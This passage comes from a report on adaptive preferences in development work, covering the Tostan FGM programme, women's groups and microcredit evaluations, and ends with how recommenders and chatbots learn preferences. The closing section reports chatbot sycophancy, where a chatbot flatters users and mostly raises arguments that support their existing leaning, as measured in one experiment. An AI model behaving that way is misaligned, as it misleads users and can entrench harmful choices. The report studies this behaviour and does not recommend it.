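The people concerned may also disagree with each other. If most of the women want a well and some would rather repair the shrine, further discussion may not settle it. They can vote, but the women who lose have agreed at most to the vote, not to the result, so the practitioner shouldn't describe the well afterwards as what the village wanted.

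### Tostan in Senegal

Tostan, a non-governmental organisation based in Thiès, Senegal, runs the best-known programme of this general kind. *The Tostan program* (Diop, Faye and colleagues, 2004) evaluates it in Kolda, a poor southern region where about 88 percent of women had undergone genital cutting. In each village, a facilitator taught a class of about thirty people, mostly women, in their own language. The class met three times a week for two hours and covered human rights, problem solving, hygiene and women's health. Participants also formed committees, met people from other villages and took part in a public declaration in June 2002, at which about 300 villages renounced cutting.

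UNFPA, the United Nations agency for reproductive health, quotes Tostan's founder, Molly Melching, as saying that mothers have their daughters cut so that the girls will be marriageable and welcome in society. A mother who stops on her own therefore puts her daughter's prospects at risk. The declaration is meant to address this risk, which largely disappears if the families whose sons might marry the girl stop as well. Melching avoids the word "mutilation" because it implies that these mothers mean to do harm. In Khader's terms, the mothers and the facilitators already share an aim, a good life for the girls.

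Diop and colleagues compared 20 of the programme villages with 20 villages of similar size and ethnic make-up in another part of the region. They didn't assign villages to the programme at random. They interviewed people before the programme and about two years later, with an extra round in the programme villages as soon as the classes ended. The table gives the women's answers in the first and last rounds.

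| Women | Approved of cutting, before | Approved, final survey | Would cut daughters in future, before | Would cut, final survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took part in the classes | 72% | 16% | 71% | 12% |
| Same villages, didn't take part | 72% | 28% | 71% | 23% |
| Comparison villages | 89% | 60% | 89% | 54% |

The two groups in the programme villages have the same "before" figures because the first survey didn't separate them. Approval fell by 56 percentage points among participants and by 29 points in the comparison villages. If the comparison villages show what would have happened anyway, the programme accounts for about half of the fall among participants, which is still a very large effect.

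The real effect could be larger or smaller than this. The comparison may understate it because Tostan also broadcast on the radio, and 12 percent of the women in the comparison villages who disapproved of cutting credited Tostan. The comparison may also overstate it, since women chose whether to attend, or their husbands chose for them. Senegal had made cutting a crime in 1999, and participants knew what Tostan hoped to hear, so some of them may have given the safe answer. Melching is also one of the evaluation's nine authors.

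Behaviour seems to have changed as well. Diop and Askew (2009), in *The effectiveness of a community-based education program on abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting*, found that cutting among daughters aged ten and under fell significantly in the programme villages but not in the comparison villages. This finding, too, relies on parents' reports of an illegal practice. They add in the abstract that knowledge and critical attitudes improved in the programme villages "without corresponding improvement" in the comparison villages. This is best read as a smaller improvement, because the earlier evaluation recorded a 29-point fall in approval in the comparison villages.

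The evaluation can't show how much of this was due to deliberation, because the programme combined discussion with medical facts, lessons on rights, radio and a public promise. One result suggests that the medical facts weren't the only cause. Between the end of the programme and the final survey, the share of participating women who could name at least two harmful consequences of cutting fell from 83 to 70 percent, but approval of cutting also fell, from 21 to 16 percent. This fits the view that women had changed their minds about the practice, or about what their neighbours expected of them, and that their disapproval no longer depended on remembering the dangers.

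A randomised trial would settle some of these questions, but there may never be one. According to Tostan's *Evaluations & Research*, a 2021 assessment with the research organisation IDinsight concluded that an experimental or quasi-experimental evaluation would require changes that distort the programme's nature. This is a little surprising, since the 2004 evaluation was quasi-experimental. It may well be impossible to assign villages at random when their families intermarry and are supposed to decide together, but the conclusion is also convenient for a programme that already has good results.

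Diop, Moreau and Benga (2008), in *Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme on the abandonment*, returned to villages that had taken part in the programme in 1998 and 1999. Many had stopped cutting after their declarations, but a lack of follow-up was a serious obstacle, and the evaluation recommended more support for the families and villages that had stopped. Tostan's *Transforming Stories* now reports that 10,324 communities have publicly declared an end to cutting and child marriage, but it is hard to know how many girls these promises have protected.

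The evidence is also a limited test of Khader's approach because a mother who approves of cutting has a preference about what happens to her daughter, while Khader's hardest cases concern people who accept harm to themselves. Those people might respond quite differently, since many people who would never complain on their own behalf will do so for a child.

### What a change of values can cost

All but one percent of the women in the Senegalese survey who came to disapprove of cutting regretted having had their own daughters cut. These women look like successes from the outside, but they have to live with having hurt their children for what they now consider no good reason. Practitioners who describe value change as liberation tend not to mention this regret.

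Besides regretting the past, a woman may find that her new values conflict with her present life. At the final round of interviews, about a fifth of the participating women who disapproved of cutting had husbands who approved of it or had no opinion. One woman in the programme said that if a husband wants his daughter cut, "the mother can do nothing". A mother who might have arranged the cutting in good conscience before the classes now has to watch it happen, or fight about it and probably lose.

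The conflict can also be within the woman. A woman who has decided she deserves as much food as her husband may still feel ashamed when she takes it, because she has spent thirty years learning to be ashamed. She may come to think the shame is foolish, and then feel ashamed of having it. Sen pointed out that adapting to deprivation spares people frustration. If discussion undoes the adaptation but not the deprivation, the frustration comes back.

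*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that practitioners should distinguish the different states that people call adaptive preferences. A good reason to do so is that people lose more by giving up some of these states than others. Someone who learns that anaemia causes dizziness loses a false belief she is unlikely to miss, whereas someone who gives up the value of self-sacrifice may lose some of her friends and much of what she was proud of.

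Practitioners still have reason to discuss values, since avoiding the subject also causes harm, much of it to the women's daughters. But a practitioner should be able to say what will be different in a woman's life if she changes her mind. If nothing will be different for some years, it would be kinder to work on her circumstances first.

Some values can't easily be discussed, because people who hold a value sacred refuse to weigh it against other things and see the weighing itself as a kind of betrayal. If someone asks a father how much money he would take for his son, he will be offended, and he would think less of himself if he considered the question. A woman who believes that God commands her modesty may react the same way to a friendly discussion of its advantages and disadvantages. Khader's procedure relies on examining trade-offs together, so the procedure itself may be disrespectful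 to this woman, however politely the practitioner follows it.

According to an informant in one of the Senegalese villages, the facilitator poorly introduced the subject of female genital cutting, and people concluded that the programme had come to fight their ancestors' culture and the principles of Islam. The village head wanted the centre closed, and all nine men who had said they would take part dropped out. The son of the president of the women's group demanded that the villagers tear down the classroom hut and expel the facilitator.

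Using force against a practice can also lead more people to believe that their religion recommends it. The share of men who thought their religion recommended cutting rose from 14 to 34 percent among participants and from 25 to 48 percent in the comparison villages. Diop and colleagues think this was probably because an important religious leader had spoken out in response to the 1999 law.

A more promising approach is to ask what the sacred value requires, without asking anyone to trade it away. The imam of Karcia, where the declaration later took place, said that Islam tells people to circumcise both boys and girls. Another imam, from the village of Saré Pathé Bouya, said he hadn't seen anywhere in the Koran that cutting girls is an obligation. Believers can argue about this without betraying their faith, though the argument is clearly one for imams and not for aid workers. This approach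 won't help when a sacred value does require the harmful practice. The practitioner has then probably reached the kind of disagreement that the procedure can't resolve.

### Whose deliberation is it?

Development agencies have promised for decades to let poor people participate, and the practice has critics. Khader cites *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), a collection edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari. The worry is roughly that a meeting can make a decision look like everyone's when the people who already had power made it.

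Some of that power is inside the group. A woman who owes money to the chairwoman will be careful about contradicting her, and the women with the least time, who are usually the poorest, don't come. In Kolda, only 64 percent of the women who had expressed interest joined the classes. Of the rest, some found the classes overcrowded, some became ill or pregnant, and some had husbands who forbade them to attend. Diop and colleagues looked at 107 women who still strongly approved of cutting afterwards, half of whom had taken the classes. These women were more likely to have joined because their husbands decided they should. Only their husbands' approval of cutting set them apart from the women who disapproved, and a discussion among women can't do much about a decision that men make at home.

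The organisers have power too. The German development agency GTZ paid for the Kolda programme through a project for eliminating genital cutting, so somebody had chosen the main aim before any villager began to talk. This isn't quite the joint choice of ends that Khader describes, though Tostan could fairly reply that the aim is good, that the classes covered much else, and that earlier villages had already declared against cutting. People also adjust what they say to what an organisation can give them. About one woman in six hoped that the programme would lead to a job, and these women had a reason to like whatever the facilitator seemed to like.

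Khader warns of this danger in *Beyond Inadvertent Ventriloquism* (2011), where she describes "unconscious unjustified paternalism", in which a person wrongly substitutes her judgement for someone else's because she has trouble distinguishing what she wants for them from what is good for them. She thinks the temptation is endemic to development work. A facilitator who cares a great deal about girls' education may sincerely believe that a group asked for a school when it asked for a road.

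Khader recommends three virtues that philosophers of care have described. A practitioner should think concretely about the particular woman she is working with rather than about "poor women", be honest with herself about her own wishes, and understand the woman's choice as part of the woman's life story. This is good advice, but it depends on the practitioner noticing an unconscious bias. Giving other people some power over the practitioner would be safer. A group could choose its own facilitator, for example, or strike a topic from the programme. An agency could also check how often its consultations end with people wanting something it hadn't planned to provide, because if that never happens, the participation probably isn't real.

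### Women's groups and newborn deaths

Better-controlled evidence comes from health programmes for mothers and babies. *Strategies to increase demand for maternal health services in resource-limited settings* describes how a local woman facilitates a series of group meetings that follow a four-phase cycle. The women identify and rank their problems, plan locally feasible solutions, carry them out and assess the results. The facilitator uses stories, games and pictures. In Nepal, one facilitator supported nine group meetings a month in a population of about 7,000.

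The idea came from the Warmi project in rural Bolivia, where deaths around birth fell from 117 to 44 per thousand births over three years. The project had no control group, so other causes could explain the fall. Researchers then ran seven cluster-randomised trials in Bangladesh, India, Malawi and Nepal, in which they randomly assigned whole areas to have women's groups or not. *Exploring the equity impact of a maternal and newborn health intervention* reports that the groups reduced newborn deaths by up to 33 percent and mothers' deaths by up to 55 percent where enough of the population took part.

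Those figures are for high coverage. Across all seven trials, *Women's Groups to Improve Maternal and Child Health Outcomes* calls the effect on deaths "promising but mixed". The groups may work if enough women join, but the researchers assigned only the groups at random, not the level of attendance. Areas where many women attend may differ from other areas in ways that also help babies survive.

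The trials show that groups of poor women with little schooling can work out effective plans, which is encouraging for Khader. They don't show that deliberation itself saved lives, because areas with women's groups also get regular meetings, new friendships, health information and a paid facilitator. To isolate the effect of deliberation, researchers would have to compare these groups with others that meet just as often but only hear messages. An existing programme called Care Groups is roughly of that kind. Its facilitators teach volunteers a set of health messages to pass on to their neighbours, and it has also shown promise.

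The trials also provide little evidence about adaptive preferences, because the mothers presumably already wanted their babies to live. They lacked knowledge, organisation and perhaps the confidence to act. The groups therefore test the part of Khader's procedure in which people choose means to a shared aim, but hardly test the part in which people examine what they value.

A few findings hint at changes in values. *Scoping review of interventions to improve continuity of postdischarge care for newborns* summarises a study by Morrison and colleagues that used observation, interviews and group discussions. Participants became more confident and spoke openly and without shame, and there was some evidence that people defied social norms, for instance by marrying outside their caste, although nobody had put caste on the agenda. Women who get used to speaking in public about childbirth may go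 on to question other things, but a few examples can't show how often that happens.

### Three questions before a medical decision

A doctor rarely has months of meetings to discuss a patient's values. She also faces a sharper choice than an aid worker between deferring to someone's wishes and overriding them, because she has to perform the operation or refuse it. Symons and Pennings recommend caution but admit that it isn't clear how doctors could exercise it while putting a patient's autonomy first.

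Heidarifar thinks doctors tend to make one of two mistakes. Some start by judging the preference to be a distortion that needs correcting, and override it for the sake of the patient's welfare. Others start by judging that it makes sense to the patient, and accept it at face value.

A thirty-year-old farm worker whose periods are painful but not dangerous might ask a surgeon to remove her womb. Heidarifar would have the surgeon consider three questions before deciding whether the request is acceptable.

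1. *How did this preference come to make sense in her circumstances?* Her employer might fine her for every day she misses, and the fields have no toilet. Several of her friends have had the operation, so she thinks of it as something women in her job do.
2. *Are meaningful alternatives realistically available to her?* Drugs might control the pain, but perhaps the nearest pharmacy is a day's journey away and she can't afford to go every month.
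3. *If there are none, what would have to change for other options to become livable?* She might need a six-month supply of the drugs, a toilet in the fields or an employer who doesn't fine people for being ill.

In the abstract of *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026), Heidarifar distinguishes the norms and material conditions around a patient from how she interprets and copes with them. The surgeon needs to know about both. Two women who work for the same employer may want the operation for different reasons, and one of them may want it even if the fines ended.

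The questions are useful because a busy doctor could ask them, and because they make her less likely to blame a patient's preferences for a problem the patient's employer caused. They also fit Khader's procedure closely, since they cover the patient's reasons, her obstacles and the means of removing them. But they don't include a standard of flourishing, so it is unclear which requests should prompt them. A doctor wouldn't have time to ask every patient, and it would be insulting to ask only poor women. Khader would have the doctor ask when a request threatens something basic, such as a young woman's long-term health.

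If the farm worker has no usable alternative this year, the surgeon still has to decide whether to operate, and the worker could lose her job if the surgeon refuses. The third question may have the best answer of the three, but a surgeon can't abolish the fines or build a toilet in the fields.

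## Changing the options people have

The farm worker's employer could end the fines and put a toilet in the fields. If he did, she might no longer want the operation, and nobody would have had to persuade her. Jayamma might likewise have moved to lighter work if the kiln owner had let women mould bricks.

Many suspect preferences are like this, including those that come from forced trade-offs. A woman who goes hungry so that her husband can work already thinks food is good for her, so there is no point in convincing her of it. She needs option expansion, which means adding or improving the options she really has and letting her choose among them. This also spares her the regrets and quarrels that a change of values can bring.

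Khader accepts that many cases call only for better conditions. But she denies that more choices or more income amount to empowerment, so she does not think practitioners should always provide as much choice and money as they can and leave people's values alone.

### Why more choices or more money may not be enough

Being able to borrow from three moneylenders instead of two barely changes a woman's life, though a formal measure of choice might count it as a gain. In *Paid Work, Women’s Empowerment and Gender Justice*, Kabeer uses the word "empowerment" only when people who were denied strategic choices become more able to make them. Strategic choices are those that shape the direction of a person's life. Taking a job is a strategic choice where women have never been free to do so, but not where everybody takes it for granted.

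Income matters more than a third moneylender, but other people change their behaviour in response to it. Khader (2018), in *Some Thoughts About Women’s Empowerment*, accepts that a wife who depends entirely on her husband's money is vulnerable to abuse and deprivation, but doubts that earning her own money removes the vulnerability. Husbands often react by spending more on themselves and less on the household, leaving the wife to pay the school fees, so her bargaining position is no better than before. If nobody else takes on the cooking and childcare, Khader expects that the wife will usually end up exhausted.

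Income can still help. Kabeer reviews research from many countries in which women with paid work gained respect from their husbands and more say in important household decisions. She also cites a study of home-based workers in urban India, where women's control over their earnings explained who made decisions better than the size of the earnings did. That finding fits Khader's view, since a practitioner who looked only at income would miss the role of control.

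### Welfare agency and feminist agency

Khader distinguishes welfare agency, the ability to improve one's own welfare, from feminist agency, the ability to identify and change sexist norms. A market trader who can pay for her own medicine has some welfare agency, even if she thinks wives should obey their husbands. A widow who campaigns against dowry while living on one meal a day has feminist agency but little welfare agency.

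Feminist agency can look unfamiliar to a Western visitor. Khader argues that outsiders should ask whether a woman is using her power to resist oppression, and that they should judge this by comparison with the past rather than with an ideal of a perfectly equal culture. For example, women who run a religious school might be resisting oppression if men had always controlled religious teaching, even if the school separates boys from girls.

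The standard of basic flourishing gives practitioners a clear reason to promote welfare agency, because people need it to stay above the minimum. The standard gives a weaker reason to promote feminist agency, because a woman can be healthy, safe and well fed while accepting that her brothers will inherit everything. A practitioner who wants to discuss inheritance with her needs another reason, such as the rule's injustice or the harm it does to other women.

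### The microcredit paradox

Microcredit programmes make small loans to poor people who have nothing to offer as security. In the model the Grameen Bank made famous in Bangladesh, five women guarantee one another's loans, and none can borrow again until all five have repaid. Supporters hoped that women with their own businesses would also gain power at home.

In *Empowerment Through Self-Subordination?*, which examines microcredit and women's agency, Khader (2014) describes what she calls the self-subordination social recognition paradox, in which women gain income and standing while conforming more closely to norms that subordinate them.

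Suppose a woman borrows money for a sewing machine. Her husband worries that people will think he can't support her, and the neighbours wonder why she talks to so many strangers. To reassure them, she serves her husband more attentively, asks his permission for every delivery and tells customers that the business is his. Soon people praise her as a good wife who also brings in money. She has more income and esteem, but she keeps both by being more deferential than she was before the loan.

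This makes sense because empowerment has more than one dimension. Her welfare agency has grown because she can now buy food and medicine, but her feminist agency may have shrunk because she has more to lose by objecting to the rules.

Kabeer reports similar behaviour among working wives in India and Bangladesh. They protect their husbands' public image as breadwinners while seeking more influence in private, and some secretly keep back earnings or open bank accounts. These women may not have adapted their values. Threatening to leave would be risky because a woman on her own is vulnerable where they live. Baber would reasonably say that they are choosing the best of the options they have.

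The philosopher David Ingram explains such pretended submission differently, using recognition theory, which the philosopher Axel Honneth developed from Hegel. On this theory, people need love, respect and esteem from others to form a secure sense of who they are. The borrower with the sewing machine depends on two groups whose expectations conflict. Her in-laws esteem her for being obedient, while the other borrowers may esteem her for being enterprising. If she refuses to give up either kind of esteem, she has to keep up a pretence. In Ingram's view, this blurs the line between choosing rationally and rationalising. She may no longer know whether she obeys because it benefits her or because she thinks she should, and this divided identity keeps her from emancipating herself.

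Ingram's account explains why women can continue to conform after they get money, since a loan can't replace their family's good opinion. The identity crisis is harder to believe as a general claim. Many people flatter their employers for years without losing track of their own opinions, and a wife with a secret bank account seems to know which part of her behaviour is an act. Ingram accepts that only empirical research can establish whether women submit for lack of recognition, lack of money or both. If lack of recognition is a large part of the reason, a women's group could help by valuing its members for things other than obedience.

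Some husbands respond to their wives' earnings with violence. Cudd replies to Khader that this is a reason to provide income and protection together. That seems right, because a beaten wife without money has even less chance of leaving. Kabeer similarly argues that women are more likely to speak up about abuse if they have a job to fall back on, a family that will take them in or a legal claim to their children. Khader can accept Cudd's reply, which concedes that income alone isn't enough. But protection from violence doesn't help a woman whose husband never hits her but stops paying the school fees when she starts earning.

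### When programmes add to women's work

Khader (2019) argues in *Global Gender Justice and the Feminization of Responsibility* that development programmes often make things worse by giving women more to do. "Feminization of responsibility" is Sylvia Chant's phrase for development that relies on women's unrecognised work while men keep or increase their power over women.

One of Khader's examples is Oportunidades, a Mexican programme that gave mothers money for their children's schooling and nutrition. In return, the mothers had to attend workshops, take the children for health checks and do unpaid jobs such as cleaning the school. A woman could lose a day's work each month travelling to the health checks and queueing. One mother, who was also a paid domestic servant, said the requirements were making her lose her health.

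Another example is a microcredit programme in Zimbabwe in which more than 90 percent of the borrowers were women. A 2005 survey found that over 40 percent of the women had become their household's main earner. Men openly told the researchers that they valued this because it gave them more leisure.

Khader argues that such programmes are unjust even when they raise women's basic well-being. People in rich countries have a duty to provide development assistance, and they are getting poor women to do that work for free. The programmes also leave women more exposed to domination by men. This argument relies on justice rather than basic flourishing, and it probably has to, since a woman may be better fed than before and still have a fair complaint about who does the work.

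Khader's cases don't establish how common the problem is, and she says the effects on well-being vary. Women also sometimes get something in exchange. Kabeer cites research from rural Ghana in which husbands used their wives' loans as an excuse to contribute less, and the wives then used this to win concessions. One wife got her husband to agree to no more children, and another insisted on schooling for the children they had.

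### What loans alone seem to do

Mahmud (2003), in *Actually how Empowering is Microcredit?*, found that microcredit in Bangladesh only slightly increased women's access to resources that widen their choices. It had a much stronger effect on their ability to exercise agency within the household. Mahmud concludes that the programmes can improve women's welfare and may reduce men's advantage in welfare, especially in poor households.

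This result is more favourable than Khader's examples would suggest, and slightly surprising, because the loans seem to have given women more say without giving them many more resources. It is good evidence for a gain in welfare agency. But a woman can have more say over the household's money without questioning why she needs permission to leave the house. Ali (2022), in *Agency achieved or not*, found roughly that pattern among extremely poor women in a Bangladeshi development programme. Contributing income improved their position in household decisions but made no significant difference to their freedom of movement or their protests against violence.

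Evaluations of loans to women in Bangladesh have reached conflicting conclusions, and *Conflicts over credit* (2001) attributes this mainly to different ideas about how power works inside a household. For instance, if a wife uses her loan to free her husband from an exploitative employer, one evaluator may see a man taking his wife's money and another a couple solving a shared problem. Kabeer found that many borrowers valued being able to free their husbands in this way.

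The results on violence are just as mixed. *A global comprehensive review of economic interventions to prevent intimate partner violence* covers eleven studies of microfinance, ten of them from Bangladesh. Two found no effect on violence, two found a reduction, and four found an increase, often only in particular circumstances, such as conservative areas. The other three suggested that violence might rise at first and fall later. All eleven were cross-sectional, comparing people at a single point in time, so the differences they found may arise because women who already had violent husbands were more or less likely to borrow.

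### Loans with and without discussion

A South African study called IMAGE (Intervention with Microfinance for AIDS and Gender Equity) added group discussion to the loans. It took place in rural Limpopo, where more than 60 percent of adults were unemployed. Borrowers met every two weeks in groups of about forty to make repayments and talk about their businesses. At ten of these meetings, trainers led an hour-long session on subjects such as gender roles, cultural beliefs, domestic violence and HIV, using methods meant to build confidence and critical thinking. The women then elected leaders, who received another week of training and helped them organise in their villages, including with men and young people.

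The researchers randomly assigned four villages to receive this programme immediately and four similar villages to receive it three years later. According to *Effect of a structural intervention for the prevention of intimate-partner violence* (2006), the risk of physical or sexual violence from a partner in the past year was 55 percent lower among participants than among comparable women in the other villages. The programme had no effect on the rate of new HIV infections in the wider community.

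That trial couldn't show whether the loans or the discussions caused the effects it found. Kim, Ferrari and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the incremental effects of combining economic and health interventions*, therefore added four villages where women had received loans from the same lender for two years without training. They interviewed 1,230 women in all.

| Women who, after two years | No programme | Loans only | Loans and training |
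| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had greater food security | 36% | 73% | 48% |
| Were better able to repay debts | 24% | 71% | 52% |
| Had greater self-confidence | 63% | 49% | 73% |
| Challenged gender norms | 43% | 52% | 61% |
| Condoned violence by a partner | 65% | 69% | 48% |
| Experienced partner violence in the past year | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The women who had only loans were, if anything, better off financially than those who also had training. Yet they were as likely to condone a partner's violence as women with no programme, and about as likely to experience it. They were also less self-confident. Their attitudes to violence concern harm to themselves, unlike the Senegalese mothers' views on cutting, so they are closer to Khader's hardest cases.

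The results suggest that better options can leave people better fed without changing what they put up with, at least within two years. Loans alone may be enough for a practitioner who only wants to reduce hunger, but probably not for one who also hopes that women will stop accepting violence.

This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Kim and colleagues did not randomly assign villages to loans with or without training. They chose the loans-only villages afterwards, interviewed the women there sixteen months later than the others, and had no measurements of the women's attitudes from before the loans. With only four villages in each group, the estimates are also very imprecise. After adjustment, trained women had a 41 percent lower risk of violence than women with loans only, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 91 percent lower risk to a risk more than three times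 as high. The difference in condoning violence is better supported, with an adjusted ratio of 0.67 and an interval from 0.50 to 0.90.

Kim and colleagues put more weight on so many results pointing the same way. This offers some reassurance, but most of the results would also have pointed that way if the villages with training already treated women better. Trained women also knew which answers the trainers would like. But Kim and colleagues note that training can make women more willing to report violence, which would hide some of the benefit.

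A trial in Mwanza, Tanzania, provides a better test. *Couples data from north-western Tanzania* describes how researchers randomly assigned 66 existing loan groups, with 1,049 women, to either ten training sessions alongside their loans or loans alone. After 29 months, the odds that a woman had experienced physical violence in the past year were 36 percent lower in the trained groups. The confidence interval, from 59 percent lower to 1 percent lower, only just excludes no effect. Still, every woman in the trial had access to loans, so the training is the likely cause of the difference.

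Neither study isolates the effect of deliberation. The sessions also provided information, and the South African women organised marches and village meetings. Neither comparison shows what discussion would achieve without loans. The loans may have kept women coming, and Kim and colleagues think meeting the women's immediate economic needs gave the trainers more than a year of contact with them.

Women given only loans still deliberate to some extent, because they talk when they meet every fortnight. In a post on individualism and women's empowerment for the blog Crooked Timber, Khader discusses Soledad Artiz Prillaman's book *The Patriarchal Political Order*. Prillaman found that in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, joining a microcredit group led women to take part in politics in ways other than voting. By talking to one another, they came to see problems such as domestic violence as political,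 and they got used to speaking in public. They still faced violent reactions, but as a group they were less vulnerable to them. Lenders might therefore get some of the benefits of training just by giving borrowers time to talk, although the low confidence of the South African women who received only loans suggests that this doesn't always happen.

Training doesn't have to be expensive. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of gender-responsive interventions for HIV* puts the extra cost of the South African sessions at $50.90 per woman during the trial and $15.30 when the programme expanded.

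### When an added option counts

An agency that opens a clinic or a loan office will probably report that it has given people a new option. Whether it has done so for a particular woman depends on three things:

- She knows of the option and can conceive of taking it herself.
- She can really take it.
- She doesn't lose another basic good by taking it.

The requirements of knowledge and real access come from the sources. Kabeer says that meaningful choice implies alternatives, which depend on both a person's resources and what her society lets her conceive of as possible. Weimer similarly asks whether a person had live alternatives and recognised them. This report infers the requirement about other basic goods from Khader's warnings about trade-offs and extra work. Using all three requirements as a single set of tests is also an inference.

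A poster about a loan scheme doesn't make a woman aware of an option if she can't read, or if she assumes that loans are for men. People may also be unable to use an option that the rules allow. In *Closing Reflection*, Enloe (2015) describes a poor rural woman who wants to leave a microcredit scheme, but whose husband slaps her when she suggests not renewing her loan. She knows that borrowers may leave, but she can't do so safely. Practitioners should therefore check whether people can leave a programme as well as join it.

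A woman may also know about a loan, be free to take it and still end up worse off in some other way. Rahman found in *Micro credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development* that many Grameen Bank borrowers kept up their repayments by taking new loans to pay off old ones, under intense pressure from bank workers and other borrowers. Their debts and the tension at home grew. An option fails the test if taking it would push a woman below the minimum in another area of her life, as it would if she had to give up sleep or physical safety. The test can't require that she give up nothing, since any job takes time.

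An option that fails this last test may still be worth offering. A tiring job can be better than no job, and the woman should decide. But the option only gives her a different forced trade-off, so the practitioner can't infer much about her values if she says no. If Jayamma turned down a moulding job because her children couldn't come with her, the practitioner would learn that she needs childcare, but not whether she still thinks moulding is men's work.

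## What AI systems do with adapted preferences now

If Jayamma turned down a moulding job, a practitioner could ask her why, but an automated job-matching service might record only the refusal and show her fewer moulding jobs in future. That would be deference, though nobody would have decided to defer. Many AI systems work roughly like this, because they learn what people want from what people choose, click on or rate highly.

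### How choices and ratings become preferences

A recommender system chooses what to show someone, such as videos, products or jobs. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) describe how it works. The system records what a person clicks on, views and lingers over. For each new item, it estimates how likely she is to click on it, watch it to the end, comment on it or ignore it. It combines these estimates into a score and shows her the highest-scoring items. Her reactions to those items then become new data.

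Developers usually judge a recommender by the same kind of data. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that the dominant accuracy measures treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. A service that stopped showing Jayamma moulding jobs would score better on those measures, because she never clicked on them.

To build a chatbot, developers train a language model on a large amount of text, then ask people which of two responses they prefer, over many pairs. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these judgements, and use its scores to reward the chatbot during further training. They now use other training material too, but human feedback is still central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

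The people who compare a chatbot's responses needn't be deprived themselves, so the chatbot won't necessarily learn from them that wives should eat last. It may instead learn that people like answers that go along with their plans. If a woman asks how to get through the day on less food, it may then just help her do it. A recommender can pick up an adapted preference from a person's record, while a chatbot is more likely to pick it up by acting on her request without questioning it.

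Both methods need some assumption about how choices relate to preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a person makes a choice *c*:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

Here *U* is utility, a number for how much she wants an outcome, and 𝔼 is the average over the outcomes that might follow. The number β describes how consistently she picks what she wants most. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she always picks the best option.

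Suppose a service asks women at many kilns whether they would rather carry bricks or mould them, and 90 percent choose carrying. If β is 1, the formula implies that carrying has a higher utility than moulding by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Asking ten times as many women would make that estimate more precise. But if most of them chose carrying because no kiln had ever let a woman mould bricks, the estimate would precisely measure what they had learned to expect. The formula treats departures from what people want as random noise, so it doesn't account for adaptation, which isn't random.

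A more complicated model could include the women's beliefs about what would happen if they tried moulding. But then many combinations of beliefs and desires would fit the same answers, and more answers of the same kind wouldn't show which combination was right.

### The case against aligning AI with preferences

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. Gabriel objected to following revealed preferences because people sometimes want things that harm them, have preferences about how other people should live, and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel quoted Sen on people who become reconciled to deprivation, and concluded that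 an AI system relying on preferences could act on data that is "heavily compromised" and reflects entrenched discrimination.

Gabriel didn't think information and good reasoning would solve the whole problem, since a well-informed person can still pursue something that harms her. An objective account of a person's interests does better, and Gabriel thought people disagree relatively little about the core elements of well-being. But such an account doesn't settle what to do when people's interests conflict, so Gabriel proposed looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Khader similarly wants people to be able to accept her standard for different reasons.

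Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise more broadly what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. On this approach, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an aligned AI system satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A person's preferences also change, and can conflict across contexts.

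Reasons matter most when preferences are adapted. A model that stores only how strongly a woman prefers to eat last omits her reason, and the response should depend on that reason.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, using standards that the people affected negotiate. This improves on satisfying preferences, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether a good assistant would question a woman's choice. A dietician sometimes has to comment on a customer's diet and a waiter shouldn't, but people use the same chatbot for both kinds of work.

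An AI system can also change the preferences it learns from. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) criticise alignment research for assuming that what people want is stable and independent of their interactions with AI. They expect people to form more of their goals through long relationships with personalised assistants. Under Khader's formation condition, the assistant would then be one of the conditions in which a preference forms. For example, a job service that never shows women moulding jobs helps make moulding look like men's work, and then records that women don't want those jobs.

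In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question the usual justification for recommender systems, which is that they estimate what users prefer and use this to recommend things that are good for them. This assumes that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic ideas that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has contradicted. It is therefore doubtful that recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

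This means that a company can't show its service is good for people just by showing that it predicts their clicks. If their preferences have adapted, even a perfect estimate of what they want wouldn't be enough. This doesn't show that recommenders harm people, and someone looking for a film may be grateful for a decent guess.

### Does an agreeable chatbot entrench what people already want?

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them, is an obvious way for a chatbot to entrench an adapted preference. A woman who leans towards putting up with something will hear mostly reasons to put up with it. The best experiment on whether sycophancy affects decisions had a more encouraging result.

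Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 American adults online in March 2026. Each faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much tax somebody owes, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation with a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer products, or a conversation with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted three minutes on average, and participants made their final choice afterwards.

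The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. Yet when Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had leaned in opposite directions, they found that talking to the chatbot reduced the gap in average choices by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap shrank significantly in ten of the thirty tasks and grew in only one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82 percent had expected the gap to grow.

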